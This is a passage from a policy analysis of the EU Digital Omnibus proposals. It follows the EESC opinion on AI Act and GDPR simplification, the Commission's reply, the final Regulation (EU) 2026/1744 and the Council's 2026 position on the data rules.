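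The Committee's sentence is not limited to public authorities, and the Data Act also requires makers of connected products to give users the data those products generate. If lawmakers applied a "strictly necessary" test to that duty, the farmer might find it harder to get the tractor's data and take it to an independent repair shop. The Committee preferred incentives for voluntary sharing and common European data spaces, which are shared frameworks for exchanging data within a sector such as health or transport. But a manufacturer that sells its own repair services may gain more by keeping the data than by sharing it.

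### Small mid-caps

The EESC supported extending simpler documentation, reporting and procedures to small mid-caps. According to the DGB, these are companies with up to 750 employees, €150 million in annual turnover and a €129 million balance sheet, three times the limits for SMEs. The two drafts would also give them lower administrative fees and milder fines under the AI Act.

The Committee insisted in its press release that only independent companies should qualify, in line with EU definitions. A subsidiary with 300 employees that belongs to a group of 20,000 should not get the concessions. EU size definitions already count the staff and turnover of linked companies, so authorities would mostly need to enforce an existing rule.

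The DGB, Germany's largest union confederation, rejected the extension altogether six days before the Committee voted. It accepted special help for small companies with few resources, but argued that competing companies should otherwise follow the same rules. It wrote that each new group of exempt companies weakens the regulation, and called the result "hidden deregulation". The Committee's independence condition does not resolve this objection, because an independent company with 700 employees can harm job applicants with a badly tested recruitment tool as easily as a subsidiary can. The Workers' Group members who voted for the opinion therefore accepted a concession that the DGB opposed.

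### Simplification and deregulation

The EESC welcomed the Commission's proposals but warned against lowering existing safeguards, particularly those in the GDPR and the AI Act. Willems said in the press release that companies, workers and consumers needed clear rules "without lowering standards in substance". Few of the package's critics would object to that aim, but they argue that the package does lower standards.

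BEUC warned of deregulation of privacy and AI rules before the Commission published its drafts, according to MLex's *EU 'digital omnibus' plan risks gutting GDPR and AI Act*. In its press release *Commission must respect EU rule-making rather than bowing to Silicon Valley* (2025), the union confederation ETUC called on the Commission to withdraw the whole package and rejected the idea that protecting workers' data is a regulatory burden. The Social Europe commentary *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) likewise described the package as deregulation in substance.

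*Possible Overlaps Between Different Legal Acts in the Field of Digital Legislation* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), a study for the European Parliament, draws a more useful distinction between administrative simplification and more substantive changes to safeguards. The single entry point is mainly administrative, since a company can send one report instead of three without anyone losing protection. The new definition of personal data changes which companies must follow the GDPR at all. The Committee's principle of cutting duplication without lowering standards is enough to justify the single entry point. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the new definition reduces protection before they could apply that principle to it, and the Committee did not take a position on that in its key points or press release.

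Turki notes that the Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment for the Data Omnibus either. This seriously weakens the Commission's case, because an estimate of what companies save does not measure what workers or consumers lose, for example if an employer refuses more access requests. The Committee did not ask for a full impact assessment in either text.

The opinion's two rapporteurs also emphasised different points. According to Willems, the opinion calls for eliminating duplicate obligations and "additional national requirements undermining the single market", while upholding social, environmental and consumer standards. He argued that lawmakers can repeal outdated and overlapping rules without lowering those standards. In the press release, Pagliara spoke about consulting workers, overseeing AI and governing datasets, and did not mention repealing rules.

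These priorities are most likely to conflict over national rules. A company operating in ten countries may see an extra national rule on employee data as an obstacle, while employees in that country see it as protection. The GDPR expressly allows member states to adopt more specific rules for employment. The DGB wanted to go further, with national rules on high-risk AI that are more favourable to workers.

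The Committee's principles of "simplification by design" and "rights by design" do not settle such conflicts, but its proposals for the single entry point show how to combine the two. The company would enter its information once, and access controls would limit who sees it.

The Committee wanted businesses, workers, civil society and scientists to take part in the Digital Fitness Check, a review the Commission launched on the same day as the two drafts. The Commission asked the sectors concerned to report conflicts between EU rules on data, online services and cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission seeking views on how to further streamline its digital legislative*. The consultation closed on 11 March 2026, a week before the Committee voted. In its reply, the Commission said the review would assess how the rules interact and their cumulative impact on businesses,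 especially SMEs, but did not mention measuring the rules' effects on workers or consumers.

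## March to December 2026: the Commission's reply and what the lawmakers decided

Parliament's lead committees voted on the AI Omnibus on 18 March 2026, the day the Committee adopted its opinion. They backed the same fixed dates for the high-risk rules as the Council. The full Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March (European Parliament, 2026).

After that, the opinion could still influence the trilogues, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission work out a joint text. But negotiators mostly settle disagreements between Parliament and the Council, and the two agreed on the dates. Lawmakers may have known the Committee's views earlier, because its INT section adopted the draft on 11 February. Committee members' organisations, such as Willems's BDI, also lobby in Brussels directly.

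The Data Omnibus left more time. The Council did not agree on its position until October, and Parliament still had none in early December.

### The Commission's reply

The Commission's written reply must date from after 7 May 2026, because the Commission used it to welcome the agreement that the co-legislators reached on the AI Omnibus that day. By then the Commission could no longer use the opinion to improve its draft. It responded only to points it "considered as essential", so its silence on a recommendation is not a rejection.

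The Commission thanked the Committee for supporting its plans for SMEs and small mid-caps, the AI Office's sandbox, the use of data in AI development and the later deadlines. But it evidently saw the risk in the Committee's open-ended wording on the deadlines. It wrote that the postponement had to be "clearly limited in time", because rules central to trustworthy AI should not "remain inapplicable for an indefinite period".

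The Commission also agreed that the AI Act should fit with product safety and other sector laws, and that legal terms need to be clear and consistent. The Committee had asked for clear definitions in the laws themselves, but the Commission suggested that practical guidance could also clarify the terms. Guidance is quicker to write and update than legislation, but it doesn't bind the courts.

The Commission merely took note of the proposal for sector rules where specific risks arise. It disagreed on AI used inside companies, where it defended the Act's existing approach.

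The Commission did not respond to the recommendations on notified bodies' capacity, transparency under Article 6(4), limits on compulsory data sharing or incentives for voluntary sharing. It also did not address the mechanism for consulting social partners that Pagliara had described. Its reply mentions social partners only once, in connection with the sector rules. The Commission promised to protect fundamental rights, health and safety when it writes guidance, including where AI affects workers, but this gives unions no formal role.

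### From the May agreement to the final regulation

Negotiators had hoped to finish the AI Omnibus in late April, but disagreements over Annex I, the list of product safety laws, delayed them, according to a law-firm article on Mondaq. They reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and the presidents of the two institutions signed Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 8 July. The law firm A&O Shearman's compliance guide, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dates the regulation's publication to 24 July and its entry into force to 27 July. The original high-risk rules would have started to apply six days later.

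The table compares the Committee's main recommendations on AI with the Commission's reply and the final law.

| Subject | Committee | Commission's reply | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | Align with harmonised standards | Delay welcome, but only with a time limit | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| Notified bodies | Align deadlines with their capacity | No response | Simpler designation, no effect on the dates |
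| Systems classed as not high-risk | Transparency towards national authorities | No response | Registration stays, with less information |
| Overlap with sector laws | Avoid unnecessary costs and delays | Agreed | Commission can limit duplicate duties; machinery gets its own rules |
| Small mid-caps | Extend simplifications to them | Support welcomed | Most simplifications extended |
| Sandboxes | Support | Support welcomed | AI Office may set up an EU sandbox |
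| Social partners | Involve them in standards "where necessary"; a consultation mechanism, according to Pagliara | No response on either | No provision |

### Fixed dates and missing standards

The lawmakers dropped the Commission's timing mechanism and kept only its two final dates. The maker of a recruitment tool must comply by 2 December 2027 even if CEN and CENELEC have not finished the standards. The Committee got the delay it supported, but without the link to the completion of standards.

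The lawmakers wrote in recital 40 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 that the Commission should have standards, guidance and other support ready in time. Recitals explain a law and help courts interpret it, but they don't create duties by themselves, so a company without a standard in December 2027 could not use recital 40 to postpone its obligations.

A binding provision does require the Commission to request standards or similar documents that cover the AI Act and the product safety laws together. A medical device maker could then follow one set of technical rules for both. The Commission must make this request "without undue delay", but the standards bodies have no deadline to finish the work. The provision does not mention unions or employers.

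Fixed dates also make the duties easier to avoid, because the lawmakers kept the exemption for systems already on the market when the duties start. Companies can now schedule a launch just before the cut-off date. Under the Commission's draft, they would not have known that date until the Commission made its decision.

The lawmakers kept the simpler designation procedure for notified bodies, but a body can submit a single application only where the relevant product safety law provides for one. Bodies that already check products under those laws have until 27 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. Recital 18 describes their interim power to assess AI systems as ending on the same date. On that reading, the power would lapse about six months before the Annex I duties begin, so a slow designation process could still leave too few bodies able to assess AI systems. The Committee's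 concern about capacity remains valid, although the lawmakers did not make the dates depend on capacity.

### Registration of systems classed as not high-risk

The lawmakers rejected the Commission's plan to abolish registration for systems that a provider considers not high-risk, and shortened the entry instead. A provider must still register the system and document its assessment, but it no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the member states where the system is available.

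This gives the public more than the Committee requested, because a job applicant or a union can still look up a system in the EU database, though without the provider's explanation. The outcome is closer to what BEUC and AK Europa wanted. The lawmakers gave "public accountability" as one reason for keeping the register, an argument that AK Europa had made but that did not appear in the Committee's key points.

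### Machinery and other sector laws

The lawmakers went further than the Commission's draft in dealing with the overlap between the AI Act and product safety laws. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where companies can skip parts of the AI Act because a product safety law already gives equal or better protection. It may not lower the overall level of protection. It must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how companies can combine the AI Act's risk and quality management with the systems they already have.

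The amendments treat machinery separately. Under the original AI Act, the maker of an AI system that stops an industrial press when a worker's hand comes too close, for example, would have had to follow both the Act and the Machinery Regulation. Most of the Act no longer applies directly to such systems. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

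This resembles the sector rules that the Committee favoured, but the Committee also wanted such rules to take account of the views of social partners and civil society. The new provisions on machinery do not require that, and the lawmakers only reminded the Commission in a recital to carry out "appropriate consultations" when it drafts the detailed rules. Leaving the role of workers' representatives to the Commission's discretion is a weakness, because factory workers have an interest in how a press detects a hand.

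The lawmakers also narrowed the definition of "safety component". AI that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Some AI in regulated products will therefore fall outside the high-risk rules.

### Smaller companies, sandboxes and the AI Office

Small mid-caps can use a simplified form for technical documentation and benefit from a lower cap on fines. They cannot use the simplified quality management system, which is open only to SMEs with no partner or linked companies. The lawmakers thereby applied a strict independence test to SMEs, much like the one the Committee had wanted for small mid-caps.

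The AI Office is allowed but not required to set up an EU-wide sandbox, with priority access for SMEs and small mid-caps. The sandbox would cover only systems that the AI Office supervises. Member states must have at least one national sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027.

The AI Office keeps its central role in supervising AI systems when the same company or group develops both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. The lawmakers added exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure, border control and the courts, but not for recruitment. If an employer outside the group uses a model developer's own recruitment tool, the national authority will still supervise that employer, so a complaint about an applicant's rejection could involve both that authority and the AI Office.

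### Workers and their representatives

The regulation contains no mechanism for consulting social partners. When the Commission writes guidelines on the AI Act, it must pay particular attention to smaller companies, local public authorities and the sectors most affected. The lawmakers did not add unions and employers' organisations to that list.

The lawmakers left Article 26(7) unchanged but postponed it with the other high-risk duties, so employers do not have to inform staff under it until 2 December 2027.

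The lawmakers softened two proposed changes that would have affected workers, though neither was among the Committee's key points. The Commission had wanted to abolish companies' duty to ensure AI literacy among their staff. Companies must now take measures to support that literacy, but need not guarantee a particular level of knowledge. The lawmakers also kept the "strictly necessary" test for using sensitive data to correct bias, which the DGB had defended.

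### Whether the opinion influenced the AI law

The lawmakers cite the Committee's opinion in the preamble. This is little evidence that it influenced them, because Article 296 of the treaty requires them to mention the opinions that the treaties oblige them to request. They also cite an opinion of the Committee of the Regions, the EU's advisory body of local and regional authorities. That opinion is dated 7 May 2026, the day of the political agreement, which was too late to have shaped it.

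A better test is whether the lawmakers adopted something that only the Committee had requested. The Committee supported the Commission's proposals on the delay, small mid-caps and sandboxes, so the result would probably have been similar without its opinion. The lawmakers did not follow the Committee where it wanted something different, such as deadlines tied to notified bodies' capacity or a formal role for social partners. The opinion may have strengthened the case for keeping some transparency under Article 6(4), but BEUC and AK Europa had asked for the register itself.

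The public documents therefore contain no evidence that the opinion changed the AI Omnibus. It could still have had influence in private, since trilogues take place behind closed doors. An opinion can also help lawmakers defend a choice they have already made, and unanimous support from employers and unions was useful to anyone who wanted a delay.

### The Council's position on the Data Omnibus

The Council turned against the new definition of personal data before the Committee voted. A Council text of 20 February removed both the definition and the Commission's power to set criteria for pseudonymisation, according to a letter to lawmakers from Business Federations from the D9+ countries (2026). The federations, from eleven countries in this group of digitally advanced EU states, said this was "not a good idea". Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* described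 the deleted provisions as the Commission's two main amendments to the GDPR.

The EU's data protection authorities had objected to the revised definition of personal data. They argued that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reported. They also opposed letting the Commission decide when pseudonymised data stops being personal. The Council's changes match this advice much more closely than they match the Committee's general call for clear definitions.

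Work on a replacement took months. On 27 May, the Cyprus presidency proposed that the European Data Protection Board issue an opinion on pseudonymisation, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. A draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) went to the member states' ambassadors on 22 June. The Council announced the governments' common position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

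The position keeps the GDPR's definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable. In an earlier working paper, the Council of the EU explained how a new Article 29a could do this. The article would move part of the GDPR's explanatory recitals into its binding provisions, including the test of what means are "reasonably likely" to be used to identify a person. The Board would then set out how to judge whether pseudonymisation effectively prevents others from identifying a person.

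The analytics firm with the delivery drivers' coded trips would still have to judge for itself whether the file is personal data, but it could use the Board's criteria to do so. The Committee had asked for clearer rules on pseudonymised data, and the Council's approach could provide them without narrowing the definition. The approach would also let the data protection authorities decide the details. The Committee's key points and press release had not said who should decide them.

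The Council went against the Committee on incident reporting. It replaced the single EU portal with one entry point in each member state, plus an EU information point and rules for cross-border reports, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The portal was the proposal the Committee had supported most clearly, and the Commission's reply had called it "a prime example" of simplification. Separate portals would limit the damage from a single break-in, but a bank that operates in several countries might have to use several of them unless the cross-border rules let it report once. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* attributes the Council's choice to differences between national laws.

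On other parts of the GDPR, the Council stayed closer to the Commission. It supported making "unfounded or excessive" requests easier for organisations to handle, so the unions' concern about access to working-time records remains. It would also let developers train AI on personal data under the GDPR's existing legitimate-interest ground, with a right to object, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

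The Council rejected the plan to let people set their cookie preferences once in the browser. It would instead extend the list of purposes that need no consent, such as measuring a website's audience. This fits the Committee's wish, as Willems describes it, for simpler consent rules in low-risk contexts, but Germany and France opposed the browser setting because they feared it would harm European businesses. Germany, Austria and Estonia still voted against the Council's position. According to Rudl's government sources, Germany had wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the changes first.

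### Parliament in December 2026

The Council cannot start negotiations on the Data Omnibus until Parliament has adopted its own position, which was due in February 2027, according to Rudl. Members of Parliament had many amendments to consider. For its *Ranking* (2026), the privacy campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 on the GDPR and ePrivacy rules alone.

That timetable may slip. On 7 December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the talks in Parliament had paused because of divisions within the European People's Party, the largest group. The federation was promoting seven amendments with other Nordic business organisations, so it follows the talks closely but has an interest in the outcome, and its account needs independent confirmation. A split would matter because the simplification programme comes from the group's own political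 family, and it would be hard to find a majority for the Commission's approach without the group's votes.
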